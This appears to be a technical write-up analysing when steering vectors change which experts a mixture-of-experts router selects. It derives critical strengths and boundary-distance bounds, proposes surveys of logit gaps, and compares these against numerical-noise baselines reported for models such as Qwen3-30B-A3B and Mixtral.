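α‖v‖ < γ / (2 · max ‖w̃_i‖)

This is equivalent to the norm bound in Labzin and colleagues' proposition, apart from a rotation of the coordinates that leaves lengths unchanged. In the example, the longest centred row is D's, with length 1.06, and v has length 1.41. The guarantee holds only up to a strength of 0.033, which is one thirtieth of the critical strength.

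One can do much better by treating each pair separately. The inputs at which experts i and j tie form a flat surface perpendicular to w_i − w_j, and the distance from the router input x to that surface is

δ_ij = (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

The smallest of these distances, over all pairs of a selected and an unselected expert, is the distance to the nearest boundary. No steering vector shorter than this can change the selection, and one of exactly this length reaches the boundary if it points straight at it.

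This distance is 0.71 for the pair A and C and also for the pair B and C, although the logits of B and C are six times closer together. The rows of W for B and C are also six times closer, so x has to move just as far to make their logits equal. The logit gap alone therefore doesn't determine how far x has to move. The distances for the other two pairs are 0.88 and 0.99.

Dividing 0.71 by the length of v gives a bound of 0.5, so the selected set is guaranteed not to change at any strength below 0.5. This bound ignores the direction of v, but it is closer to the true value than the bounds that use the actual shifts because it pairs each lead with the two experts it belongs to.

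| Condition | What it uses | Strengths guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | every lead and every differential shift | below 1.0 |
| Distance to the nearest boundary | every lead, differences between rows of W, length of v | below 0.5 |
| Largest unselected shift minus smallest selected shift | γ and two shifts | below 0.111 |
| Half-gap rule | γ and the largest absolute shift | below 0.1 |
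| Half-gap rule on probabilities | probability gap and largest probability change | below about 0.074 |
| Norm bound | γ, longest centred row, length of v | below 0.033 |

The strength at which a pair meets depends on the distance and the angle:

α = δ_ij / (‖v‖ · cos θ_ij)

where θ_ij is the angle between v and w_j − w_i. For A and C the cosine is 0.5, so they meet at twice the strength they would need if v pointed straight at their boundary.

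The third entry of v makes the vector longer without changing any logit. Leaving it out of the length raises the guarantee based on the nearest boundary from 0.5 to 0.71. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 6% of a random direction's squared length lies in the directions that can affect the ranking, so measuring only that part would raise a length-based guarantee about fourfold.

A strength slightly above α* changes the selection but leaves the two experts nearly tied, so a tiny further change could reverse the flip. C leads A by 0.1 only once the strength reaches 1.17. Wong and colleagues use a similar calculation. If one input puts i ahead of j by a margin η and another puts j ahead of i by η, the two inputs must be at least 2η / ‖w_i − w_j‖ apart. They use this separation to put an upper bound on how many different selections a router with a narrow internal bottleneck can produce.

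### Whether an abandoned set can return

For a linear router, the inputs that lead to a particular set S satisfy one inequality for each selected–unselected pair:

(w_i − w_j) · x > 0

With a bias in the router, the right-hand side becomes b_j − b_i. Either way, each inequality holds for inputs on one side of a flat surface, and the router selects S where all the inequalities hold. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on these regions, called cells there.

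As α increases, a vector added to the router input moves x along a straight line. The region where the layer selects S is convex, so if the layer selects S at strength 0 and at some higher strength, it also selects S at every strength in between. Once the layer stops selecting a set as α increases, it therefore never selects that set again. If a token keeps its original selection at the highest planned strength, the lower strengths don't need testing.

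However, an individual expert can leave the selected set and return as the steering strength increases. Suppose a layer selects two of three experts with logits 2, 1 and 0.1, and the vector shifts them by −1, 0 and 1 per unit of strength. Above strength 0.9, the third expert's logit exceeds the second's, so the third expert replaces the second. Above strength 1.0, the first expert's logit is below the second's, so the second expert returns and replaces the first. The layer selects three different sets over this range, and none of them recurs.

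Convexity also holds when the vector is added before a bias-free RMSNorm, because dividing every logit by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. It can fail if the router adds a bias after the normalisation. The running example shows this with gains of 1/√3, a bias of 0.05 for C, and the router-invisible direction (0, 0, 1) added to h = (1, 0, −2). At strength 0, the residual stream's norm is large enough for the bias to put C just ahead of B, 0.676 to 0.671. Between strengths 0.27 and 3.73, the norm is smaller and B is ahead. Above 3.73, C leads B again, so the router selects the original set of A and C. The condition for a tie now contains rms(h + αv), and squaring it gives a quadratic equation with up to two solutions per pair of experts.

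Sigmoid scores with a selection correction can have the same effect even when v is added directly to the router input. An example is a router with logits of 3.0, 2.5, 2.4 and 1.3 for experts A to D, a correction of 0.01 for C, and a vector that lowers every logit by 1 per unit of strength.

| Strength | A | B | C, with correction | D | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.786 | A, C |
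| 2 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.332 | A, B |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.024 | A, C |

C's correction decides the order at either end of the sigmoid, where the curve is flat, but B's higher logit outweighs the correction in the steep middle.

For such a router, the ratio formula no longer gives the critical strength. Finding it requires computing the corrected scores at many strengths between zero and the intended one, then narrowing down where the selected set first changes. With the original logits and shifts of the running example, giving C a correction of 0.01 lowers the critical strength from 1.0 to about 0.89. Without corrections, the formula and the convexity argument still apply.

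### How likely a random direction is to cause a flip

A vector with a random direction gives a useful comparison. Let it have length r in m dimensions. If m is large, its component along any fixed direction follows approximately a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation r/√m. The differential shift between experts i and j is this component multiplied by ‖w_j − w_i‖. The probability that j overtakes i is therefore about

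Φ(−(z_i − z_j)√m / (r‖w_j − w_i‖)) = Φ(−δ_ij √m / r)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the two experts at the selection boundary, z_i − z_j is the boundary gap γ.

If all the normalisation gains were 1, the router input in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have length √2,048, or about 45. A random vector a tenth as long would have a component with standard deviation 0.1 in any given direction. The vector would cross a boundary at distance 0.1 with probability 16%, at 0.2 with probability 2.3%, and at 0.3 with probability 0.13%. A vector pointing straight at the nearest of these boundaries would need a length of 0.1, about 1/45 of the random vector's length.

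These figures are for one pair, but a token in this model has 960 pairs in each layer. The probability that the selection changes is at least the largest of the pair probabilities and at most their sum. Its exact value depends on how the boundaries are arranged around x.

Tran Huu and colleagues analyse a random walk instead of a single random vector. In their model the router input drifts as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with no preferred direction. The probability that it has reached a boundary by time t is at least

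2(1 − Φ(r_min / √t))

where r_min is the distance to the nearest boundary, scaled by the strength of the noise in that direction. For a single boundary and noise of equal strength in all directions, this is twice the probability in the earlier formula with r/√m = √t. The factor of two arises because a walk counts as soon as it touches the boundary, even if it later wanders back.

In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 in each direction gives a lower bound of 32%. The true probability is at least 53%, because the formula counts only one of the two perpendicular boundaries at that distance.

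They also prove that the walk almost surely first meets a boundary where exactly two experts tie. A tie among three experts requires two independent differences to reach zero at once, and a random walk in two dimensions has probability zero of hitting a given point. A related result is that the fraction of a ball of radius R within a small distance ε of a tie among n + 1 experts shrinks in proportion to (ε/R)^n, so ties between two experts account for nearly all the volume near the boundaries. The proofs assume that there are fewer experts than input dimensions and that the rows of W are linearly independent.

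As its strength grows, a steering vector in a typical direction likewise crosses these ties one at a time, and each crossing replaces one expert. It may cross several by the time it reaches full strength.

None of this shows how many real tokens are close to a boundary. Normalised router inputs do not fill a ball evenly, and text could concentrate them near boundaries or away from them. For this reason, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) needs a separate condition on the input distribution. Without it, a small change in the router's parameters could change which experts are selected for a non-negligible share of inputs.

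Steering vectors also need not behave like random ones. Tran Huu and colleagues list structured perturbations, which include steering vectors, as a limitation of their analysis. A difference-of-means vector points along a direction in which the model's activations vary, and the router may have learned to respond to the same variation. The vector's component towards a boundary could then be much larger than r/√m. It could also be smaller if the steered property is unrelated to how the layer chooses experts.

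The steering vector is the same for every token. Adding it at the router input therefore raises the logits of the same experts each time, whereas fresh random noise would favour different experts on different tokens. Even if the vector changes few selections, most of those changes could be towards the same few experts.

### The jump in the layer's output

At the critical strength, the two tied experts have the same gate weight g, so the layer's output jumps by g times the difference between their outputs.

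In the running example, C replaces A when both have a logit of 1.5 and B has 1.7, so A's gate weight falls from 0.62 before steering to g = 0.45 at the swap. The gate weight of any top-ranked expert also falls before a swap, because the expert must become the lowest-ranked member of the selected set before it can leave. The upper limit of 1/k on g therefore applies whichever expert drops out.

In a sigmoid router with a selection correction, σ(z_i) + c_i equals σ(z_j) + c_j at a tie, so the uncorrected scores that determine the weights differ by

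σ(z_j) − σ(z_i) = c_i − c_j

If an expert replaces another only because its correction is larger, its score before correction is lower than that of the expert it replaced. If the layer then divides the selected experts' scores by their sum, the weights of the other selected experts also change.

Tran Huu and colleagues measured such jumps in a small model trained on the image collection CIFAR-10, where the router selects four of 32 experts in each layer. They sampled thousands of random inputs to find a boundary with a large jump, then moved the input across it at a right angle in ever smaller steps. The difference in output did not shrink to zero with the step size. Because they looked for large jumps and plotted only one output dimension, the experiment shows that substantial jumps exist but does not establish their typical size.

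They also propose removing the jumps by letting in any unselected expert whose logit is within ε of the kth highest, with a weight that falls smoothly to zero at the edge of this band. This made the output continuous when applied to the same trained weights. A small language model trained with the method reached a perplexity of 34.35 on the WikiText-103 test set, compared with 35.52 for ordinary top-2 selection, but it ran an average of 2.5 experts per token.

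The extra experts probably explain part of this improvement. In another comparison, the smoothed model reached 33.30 with an average of 4.5 experts, only slightly better than the 33.41 of an ordinary model that always ran five. With smoothing, a steering vector could still replace one expert with another, but the replacement would be spread over a range of steering strengths, with both experts running in between.

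## Measuring how close real tokens sit to the selection boundary

A token's router logits and the steering vector determine its critical strength. The number of tokens with a low critical strength depends on the model and the text, so it has to be measured by surveying real tokens. One run of the unmodified model gives the boundary gap γ for every token in every layer, so the survey doesn't require steering. A limited literature search found no published distribution of γ for a released model. Several papers report related quantities, which suggest that small gaps are common in models with many experts.

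### Recording the gaps

A survey takes five steps:

1. Choose text that resembles the intended use. For a chat model, this means formatted conversations that include the model's own replies.
2. Run the unmodified model and record every expert's router logit for each token in each MoE layer, before any softmax.
3. For each token and layer, sort the logits and subtract the (k+1)th highest from the kth highest.
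4. For each layer, report low and middle quantiles of γ, such as the 1st, 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles, and the share of tokens below a few fixed thresholds, such as 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2.
5. Divide the gaps by a measure of scale and report the same figures again.

The low quantiles of the logit gap matter most, since a weak steering vector flips selections mainly where the gap is small. Each layer needs its own figures because an average over layers can hide one layer with many near-ties.

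For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router logits for 100,000 tokens take up about 2.5 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, while the gaps alone take up about 19 megabytes. The full logits are worth keeping because the exact flip condition for a vector chosen later involves every pair of selected and unselected experts.

A survey contains less independent evidence than its token count suggests, because tokens in the same document share much of their context. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) recorded router logits for 285,107 tokens per layer, but from only 61 documents. Error bars should therefore be computed by resampling whole documents.

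Rounding can distort the smallest gaps. Many models compute router logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or differ by at least that much. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), margins in Qwen3-30B-A3B and a smaller open model, OLMoE, can be as small as this spacing, so some of the near-ties may be exact ties. Recording the router input and redoing the multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic recovers the finer differences. The survey should also save the set of experts the model selected, because the recomputed ranking can differ from it, just as inference and training engines can disagree about near-tied experts.

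If a router adds a bias, the logits need to include it. If the router ranks experts by corrected sigmoid scores, the relevant gap is between those scores, and its units differ from those of a logit gap.

### Putting the gaps on a common scale

Doubling every entry of W doubles every boundary gap, but it also doubles every logit shift, so the critical strengths stay the same. A model with larger gaps may therefore need no more steering to change its selection. To compare models, one can divide γ by the spread of the logits. Brogueira and colleagues measure spread by subtracting each token's mean logit from its logits, then taking the root mean square of the results over all experts and tokens in a layer.

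Their results show how much this matters. They trained four models that differ only in the function that turns logits into probabilities. One uses softmax, and the other three use functions that can give an expert a probability of exactly zero. Each layer selects two experts, and the gap in this table is between those two, so it is a different quantity from γ but has the same problem of scale. The figures are averages over four MoE layers in models with about a billion parameters, and the last column is the ratio of the two averages.

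| Function | Spread of logits | Median gap between top two | Median gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| Sparsemax | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 2-normmax | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.61 |

In raw logits, the softmax model has by far the largest median gap. Relative to the spread, it has the smallest.

A few experts with very high logits increase the spread of a token's logits without changing those of the experts at the boundary, which makes the scaled gap look smaller. The interquartile range of each token's logits is less sensitive to such outliers.

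For a particular steering vector, dividing each lead by the differential shift works better, because the smallest of these ratios is the critical strength α*. A survey can then report the share of tokens in each layer whose α* is below the planned strength. If the vector passes through a bias-free RMSNorm first, the survey also has to record rms(h).

### Why other gaps are poor substitutes

Papers on routing more often report gaps between probabilities, or between the two highest-ranked experts. Neither is a reliable guide to γ.

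If p is the softmax probability of the expert ranked k+1, the probability gap at the boundary is

p · (exp(γ) − 1)

This is roughly pγ when γ is small, so it depends on how much probability the higher-ranked experts leave for the others. In the running example, raising A's logit from 2.0 to 5.0 leaves γ at 0.1 but shrinks the probability gap from 0.025 to 0.0027. Measured by probability gap, the token would then appear about nine times closer to a flip, although the same change in the logits of B and C would swap them in either case.

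The gap between the top two experts is the boundary gap only if the router selects a single expert. When k is larger, both of those experts are selected. *L2R* (2026), which proposes a new router, uses the top-two gap as its routing margin and reports the share of tokens for which it is below 0.2. That share is 94% for the existing X-MoE router and between 67% and 99.9% for three versions of the new one. The routers compute their scores differently, so a fixed threshold of 0.2 can't show which is closer to a tie without the spread of each router's scores.

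The top gap will usually be larger than γ, because scores fall fastest at the top of the ranking. Brogueira and colleagues ran their billion-parameter softmax model with one, two and four experts per layer, and the selected experts held 25.5%, 34.0% and 43.4% of the router's probability. This implies roughly 25.5% for the highest-ranked expert, 8.5% for the second and under 5% each for the third and fourth, although changing the number of experts also changes the inputs to later routers. When the layer selects two experts, the steepest drop is therefore between those two, above the selection boundary between the second and third.

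### What independent logits would give

A null model gives a rough idea of what gaps to expect before any measurement. Suppose that the n logits are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so that one unit is one standard deviation. Let t be the value that a fraction k/n of them exceed on average. Near t there are about n · φ(t) logits per unit, where φ is the standard normal density, so neighbouring logits are on average about

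1 / (n · φ(t))

apart. For 8 of 128 experts, t is 1.53 and φ(t) is 0.123, which gives a mean boundary gap of about 0.06. If the gaps also follow an exponential distribution, which is a good approximation when many logits lie near the boundary, the share of tokens below any threshold follows from the mean. The table uses means calculated more precisely than this formula allows.

| Selected | A model with these numbers | Mean boundary gap | Tokens within 0.05 of the boundary |
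|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.38 | 12% |
| 4 of 128 | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 37% |
| 8 of 64 | OLMoE | 0.075 | 48% |
| 8 of 128 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.063 | 55% |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe the named models. They show only that selecting more experts from a larger pool puts the boundary where logits are crowded, so small gaps there need no special explanation. The gap between the top two logits can be a misleading guide to the boundary gap. With 128 experts, it would average about 0.35 in this model, more than five times the mean boundary gap.

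Trained routers depart from the null model of independent normal logits. With 27 experts per layer, as in the billion-parameter models of Brogueira and colleagues, the null model gives a median gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between the top two logits. The median gap in their softmax model is 1.05 times the spread, so its top expert stands out much more than it would by chance. The logits at the selection boundary could still be as crowded as in the null model, or more so, because the outliers account for part of the spread.

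### What published measurements show

*Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the most informative study of the ranking around the boundary. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, and recorded the softmax probabilities of all 128 experts for the prompt and the generated text. They ranked the experts for each token in each layer, then averaged the probability at each rank over all tokens and layers.

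The averages fall by more than 3.9 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5 (about one point per rank), but by less than 1.5 points from rank 5 to rank 32 (under 0.06 points per rank). The router selects eight experts, so its cut-off lies on the flat part of the curve. The same shape appears in Ling-Lite-1.5, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In all four models, two to four experts typically stand out, and the other selected experts have probabilities similar to those of unselected ones.

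The drop from rank 8 to rank 9 in this curve is the mean probability gap at the boundary, because the difference between two averages is the average difference. If the eighth expert has a probability of 2% (an assumed figure) and the ninth has 0.055 percentage points less, their logits differ by 0.028, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The number of selections a weak vector flips depends on how many gaps lie close to zero, which an average over tokens and layers does not show.

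*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* provides indirect evidence about the gaps by comparing OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B with compressed versions of each. Four-bit compression changed the set of selected experts in 40–57% of combinations of layer and token position. The gaps must therefore often be small compared with the change that compression makes to the logits. Some of that change accumulates from earlier layers, so the figure does not give the gap at any one router.

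Tran Huu and colleagues come closest to measuring γ directly. During the training of a single small language model that selects two of 16 experts, they counted how many experts had a logit within ε of the second-highest, for values of ε from 0.1 to 4, and plotted the averages over the course of training. A token has γ below ε exactly when at least one unselected expert is within that distance. The average number of unselected experts within ε is therefore an upper limit on the share of tokens with γ below ε, but it can be much higher than that share if a few tokens have many experts near the boundary.

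Other measurements disagree on how routing changes with depth. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (Shahout, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined Mixtral 8x7B on three datasets, using 10,000 samples for prompts and 2,000 for generation. It measured the total probability of the top two experts and the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. Early and late layers concentrate probability on a few experts, while middle layers spread it more evenly. The contrast is strongest on Wikipedia text and weakest on school mathematics problems.

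The total probability of the top two experts does not determine γ, so a low total in Mixtral's middle layers doesn't show that selections there are the easiest to flip. If the first three experts have probabilities of 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03, the top two hold 93%, but the second and third are tied and γ is 0. If the top two have 0.25 each and the other six share the rest equally, the top two hold 50% and γ is 1.1.

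Li, Jin and colleagues measured router logits across layers in a post on router z-loss, a training penalty that keeps these logits from growing too large. Their model selects eight of 512 experts and had trained for 40,000 steps without the penalty. (The post gives this as 16 billion tokens, but its batch size and context length imply about 168 billion.) They plot the top expert's logit minus the eighth's, and treat a small difference as a sign that the selected experts are almost interchangeable with their neighbours. They argue that routers in early layers have weak preferences because the hidden states there are not yet diverse enough, whereas a few experts tend to dominate in later layers.

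This is the opposite of the pattern in Mixtral's early layers, though the two studies use different measures and one of the models was still in training. The post's measure also covers only the selected experts. Eight nearly equal experts could all score far above the ninth, which would make the selection very stable.

In the softmax model of Brogueira and colleagues, the median gap between the top two router logits is 0.94, 1.00 and 0.99 in the first three MoE layers and 0.68 in the last. With 2-normmax, it falls from 1.04 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Even within one architecture, the function applied to the logits changes how the gap varies with depth, so measurements from one model are a weak guide to another.

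### How much a change near the boundary matters

Near-ties matter less if the experts on either side of the boundary are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues tested this by halving the number of selected experts in five models. When the models always generated the most probable token, accuracy on the science questions and mathematics problems stayed about the same. The lower-ranked half of the selected experts, which includes those most likely to swap, therefore contributes little to a typical answer.

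This finding may not extend to models that select only two experts. When Brogueira and colleagues reduced their billion-parameter softmax model from two experts to one, its loss rose by 0.11 nats (about 11% higher perplexity).

The lower-ranked experts also matter more when a model samples many answers. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B and Ling-Lite-1.5, using slightly more than half the usual number of experts. The share of problems with at least one correct answer fell substantially, although single deterministic answers were as accurate as with the usual number.

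They then replaced the lower-ranked experts instead of removing them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method keeps the top five experts and fills the other three places at random from ranks 6 to 32, favouring higher logits. It does this at every layer and token, and weights the chosen experts by their original scores. On 79 mathematics problems that the model almost always solved, the success rate fell by only 0.1%, compared with 2.6% when they raised the temperature of ordinary token sampling. Reliability dropped noticeably when the method kept fewer than half of the top experts.

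Of 13 problems that the model had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts, it found a correct answer to four with the method and to one at the higher temperature. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because the earlier attempts had failed, so some of the successes could be luck. The method also raised the share of science questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 85.4% to 91.9%.

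Random changes near the boundary therefore seem to affect how the model reaches an answer more than the average quality of its answers. A steering vector may have a larger effect with the same number of flips because it favours the same experts at every token, so its effects are less likely to cancel.

The effect also depends on the token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, took correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems and changed which experts were selected for one token in one layer. They drew 32 alternative sets of eight from the 32 highest-scoring experts and measured the probability each set gave the solution's next token. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average probability across the alternative sets was above 90% for 79% of tokens. For those tokens, the choice of experts made almost no difference, with a probability of 99.6% for the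 usual set and 99.8% for the best set tried.

For another 7% of tokens, the alternative sets gave the correct next token an average probability of 50% or less. The usual set gave it 40.2%, and the best set gave it 60.6%. This gap exaggerates the effect of a typical swap because the best of 33 sets was chosen after seeing the answer, and each alternative could replace several experts at once. The usual set did about as well as the average alternative, so a random change was roughly as likely to help as to harm. In the first layer, the gap between the usual and best sets for such uncertain tokens was only 11.4 percentage points.

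The compression experiments suggest that routing changes account for a larger share of the total effect when the disturbance is mild. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reran the compressed models with the original models' router logits, which restored both the selected experts and their gate weights. Comparing the runs indicates that routing accounted for 7–15% of the changes in token decisions at four bits and 48–66% at eight bits. This may be because a smaller disturbance shrinks the continuous part of the error, while each routing flip still replaces a whole expert. Some of the flips at eight bits may come from exact ties. If weak steering vectors behave like mild compression, routing changes could cause much of their effect even when few tokens are routed differently, but these experiments did not involve steering.

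### Boundary mass

Boundary mass is the probability that a token's gap is at most w:

B(w) = P(γ ≤ w)

A survey can estimate this quantity by reporting the share of tokens below a threshold. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) introduced the term in the case of routers that select a single expert, where γ is the gap between the top two expert scores. The paper uses it to bound the difference between such a router and one that mixes all experts with softmax weights.

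For two experts, Rastegar proves that boundary mass is proportional to w when w is small. If S(x) is the difference between their logits and p(x) is the probability density of the inputs, then

B(w) ≈ 2w · ∫ p(x) / ‖∇S(x)‖ dA

where the integral runs over the surface on which the two experts tie. It adds up the density of inputs along that surface and divides by the slope of the logit difference, because a steeper slope makes the region with |S| ≤ w thinner. The factor of two counts both sides of the surface. For a linear router whose input x is the variable, the slope is constant and equals ‖w_1 − w_2‖.

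The result requires that the slope does not vanish near the surface, that the density is bounded and continuous, and that the inputs do not pile up on the surface. A simple case is a logit difference that follows a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ:

B(w) ≈ 2w · φ(b/σ) / σ

If σ is 1 and the mean logit difference between the two experts is zero, about 8% of inputs have a gap below 0.1. If the mean difference is two standard deviations, about 1% do.

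For more than two experts, Rastegar proves an upper bound on boundary mass that is linear in w, but does not prove that boundary mass is proportional to w. The proof adds up, over all pairs of logits, the probability that the two lie within w of each other. Since γ is always the difference between two logits, the bound also holds for routers that select k experts. The bound is loose because 128 experts form 8,128 pairs, and most ties between them happen far from the selection boundary.

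The tokens in a real text are a finite set of points, so a smooth density only approximates their distribution. One can check the approximation by dividing the measured share of tokens with γ below w by w, for several small values of w. As w shrinks, the ratio should settle at a constant f(0), the density of γ at zero. If it keeps rising, tokens are concentrated at or near ties and the linear rule fails. Rounding to bfloat16 or having two experts with nearly identical rows in W can cause this.

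### Predicting how many selections a weak vector flips

The density at zero also determines how often a weak steering vector changes the selection. Let D be the differential shift between the experts ranked k and k+1. When α is small, almost every flip is a swap between these two, because a token rarely has another pair just as close. The selection therefore flips when

γ < αD

Among tokens with a given positive D, the share with a gap this small is about f(0) · αD. Tokens with a negative D do not flip, since the vector widens their gap. Averaging over all tokens gives

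share of tokens flipped ≈ α · f(0) · (mean of max(D, 0))

The mean includes only tokens near the boundary, and each negative D counts as zero. It can differ from the mean over all tokens if the experts that tend to tie respond unusually to the vector.

As an invented example, suppose a survey of one layer covers 200,000 tokens, of which 6,000 have a gap below 0.01. That is 3% of tokens in an interval of width 0.01, so f(0) is 3 per unit of logit. Suppose that D is positive for 40% of those 6,000 tokens and averages 0.2 among them. The mean of max(D, 0) is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. At a strength of 0.1, the predicted share is

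0.1 × 3 × 0.08 = 0.024

or 2.4% of tokens. Steering in the opposite direction can give a different rate. If D averages −0.3 among the other 60%, a strength of −0.1 would flip 0.1 × 3 × 0.18, or 5.4%.

The approximation gets less accurate as the strength grows. At a strength of 1, it predicts 24% for the positive direction, but if the gaps follow an exponential distribution with the same density at zero and every positive D is exactly 0.2, the boundary pair swaps in only 18% of tokens. Other pairs also start to contribute at such strengths. If the full logits are saved, the exact test is more reliable, and the approximation is mainly useful for comparing many vectors or working from published summaries.

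For a vector added before a bias-free RMSNorm, D has to be divided by each token's rms(h) before averaging.

Together, the formula and the null model give an estimate of how sensitive a model with many experts could be. If a vector's logit shifts are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, the difference D between two of them has standard deviation s√2, so the mean of max(D, 0) is s/√π, or about 0.56s. When αs is 1% of the spread of the logits, the predicted share of flips is about 9% for 8 of 128 experts and 1.5% for 2 of 8. These percentages depend on all the assumptions of the null model.

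Even a low flip rate per layer can affect most tokens. If each of 48 layers flipped 2.4% of selections, a token would have 1.15 flips on average. If the flips were also independent across layers, 69% of tokens would have at least one.

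## Using numerical noise as a baseline for selection flips

Even without steering, a model can select different experts for the same text because rounding errors vary between runs. The share of selections that change for this reason is the noise baseline, and only flips beyond it count as an effect of a steering vector. For Qwen3-30B-A3B running in two different programs, the baseline was about 10% of selections, four times the 2.4% in the invented steering example above.

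### Why the same text can lead to different experts

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In bfloat16 (BF16), representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Most GPU code keeps running sums at higher precision, which makes the errors far smaller. But each router logit in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a sum of 2,048 products, and the layers before the router compute many more such sums.

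Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the order of addition varies in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. Software picks its kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU, according to the hardware, the number format and the batch size. Two kernels for the same operation may add in different orders. On a busy server, requests join and leave the batch, so the same prompt may go through different kernels each time. Two programs may also run the same model at different precisions. For example, in *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate text in an 8-bit format and train in BF16.

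These differences are usually tiny, so at first they flip only selections that are almost tied. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small language models many times with the same seed and data, changing only how the work was divided among processes. Repeated runs with the same division were bit-identical. When the division changed, 0.06–0.10% of selections differed after 16 training steps, and their median boundary gap was 380 to 700 times smaller than that of the other selections. By step 128 most selections differed, because the early flips had caused the weights to diverge. Steering experiments keep the weights fixed, so only the early result is relevant to them.

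The baseline should be higher in models with many experts. When Xin went from selecting 2 of 8 experts to 16 of 64, the share of gaps below 1% of the spread of a token's scores rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. The null model of independent normal logits gives about 2.6% and 18% for the same two settings.

### One model in two engines

Ma and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an inference engine generates responses and a separate training engine computes the updates. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in the inference engine SGLang on 2,048 mathematics problems, which produced about 20 million response tokens. They then ran the same text through the training engine Megatron and compared which experts the two engines selected for every token, including prompt tokens.

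About 10% of selections differed, counting each token in each layer separately. The selection differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six of the 48 routers per token on average.

The engines also assigned different probabilities to the response tokens. The estimated KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 1.535 × 10⁻³, compared with 0.64 × 10⁻³ for Qwen3-8B, a dense model.

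To find out how much of this came from routing, Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the inference engine selected and made the training engine use the same ones, a method they call rollout routing replay. The training engine still computes the gate weights from its own logits, but takes the softmax over the recorded experts.

Replay reduced the divergence to 0.75 × 10⁻³, removing about half of the total and 88% of the excess over the dense model. The 88% figure is rough because Qwen3-8B differs from the MoE model in other ways besides lacking experts.

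A separate test covered four models.

| Model | Routed experts | KL divergence without replay (× 10⁻³) | With replay (× 10⁻³) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 64 | 4.06 | 1.17 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 8 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 52% |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 64 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 48% |

The reduction is as large in Mixtral as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, although a router with eight experts should have far fewer near-ties. One possible reason is that a swap in Mixtral can move up to half of the layer's gate weight, compared with an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

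Most of these flips barely changed the output. In the same test with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for only about one token in 3,900. With replay, this fell to one in 170,000. The mismatch still disrupted reinforcement learning. In experiments with a single update per batch, three of four training runs without replay collapsed, while all four with replay remained stable.

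Several training systems released in 2026 support replay, but their developers disagree about its value. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most important MoE-specific change for stable training. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) offers it but leaves it off in its main demonstration, because asynchronous training has many other sources of mismatch. Jin and colleagues object that replay biases the updates, since an expert that only the training router would have selected for a token receives no direct gradient from that token. Ma and colleagues measured a 3.45% slowdown from replay, while *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.9% in its own system and 32% in veRL.

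### What the 10% figure implies

If each of 48 routers flipped independently with a probability of 10%, the share of tokens with at least one flip would be

1 − 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.994

So only 0.6% of tokens would keep all their selections, but in the experiment about 6% did. Differences in flip rate between layers cannot explain this, because with independent flips and a fixed average rate, unequal rates would leave even fewer tokens unaffected than equal rates would.

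The flips must therefore cluster within tokens, but the clustering need not be strong. If each token had its own flip rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, 6% of tokens would have no flips. The cause may be that some tokens have wide gaps in most layers. Alternatively, one flip may cause others because it changes the input to every later router.

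An average of six flipped routers per token implies a flip rate of 12.5%, slightly above the reported 10%. Rounding may explain the gap, as may the fact that Ma and colleagues averaged within each response before looking across responses, which can give short responses extra weight. At 12.5%, independent flips would affect at least one router for 99.8% of tokens, which strengthens the case for clustering.

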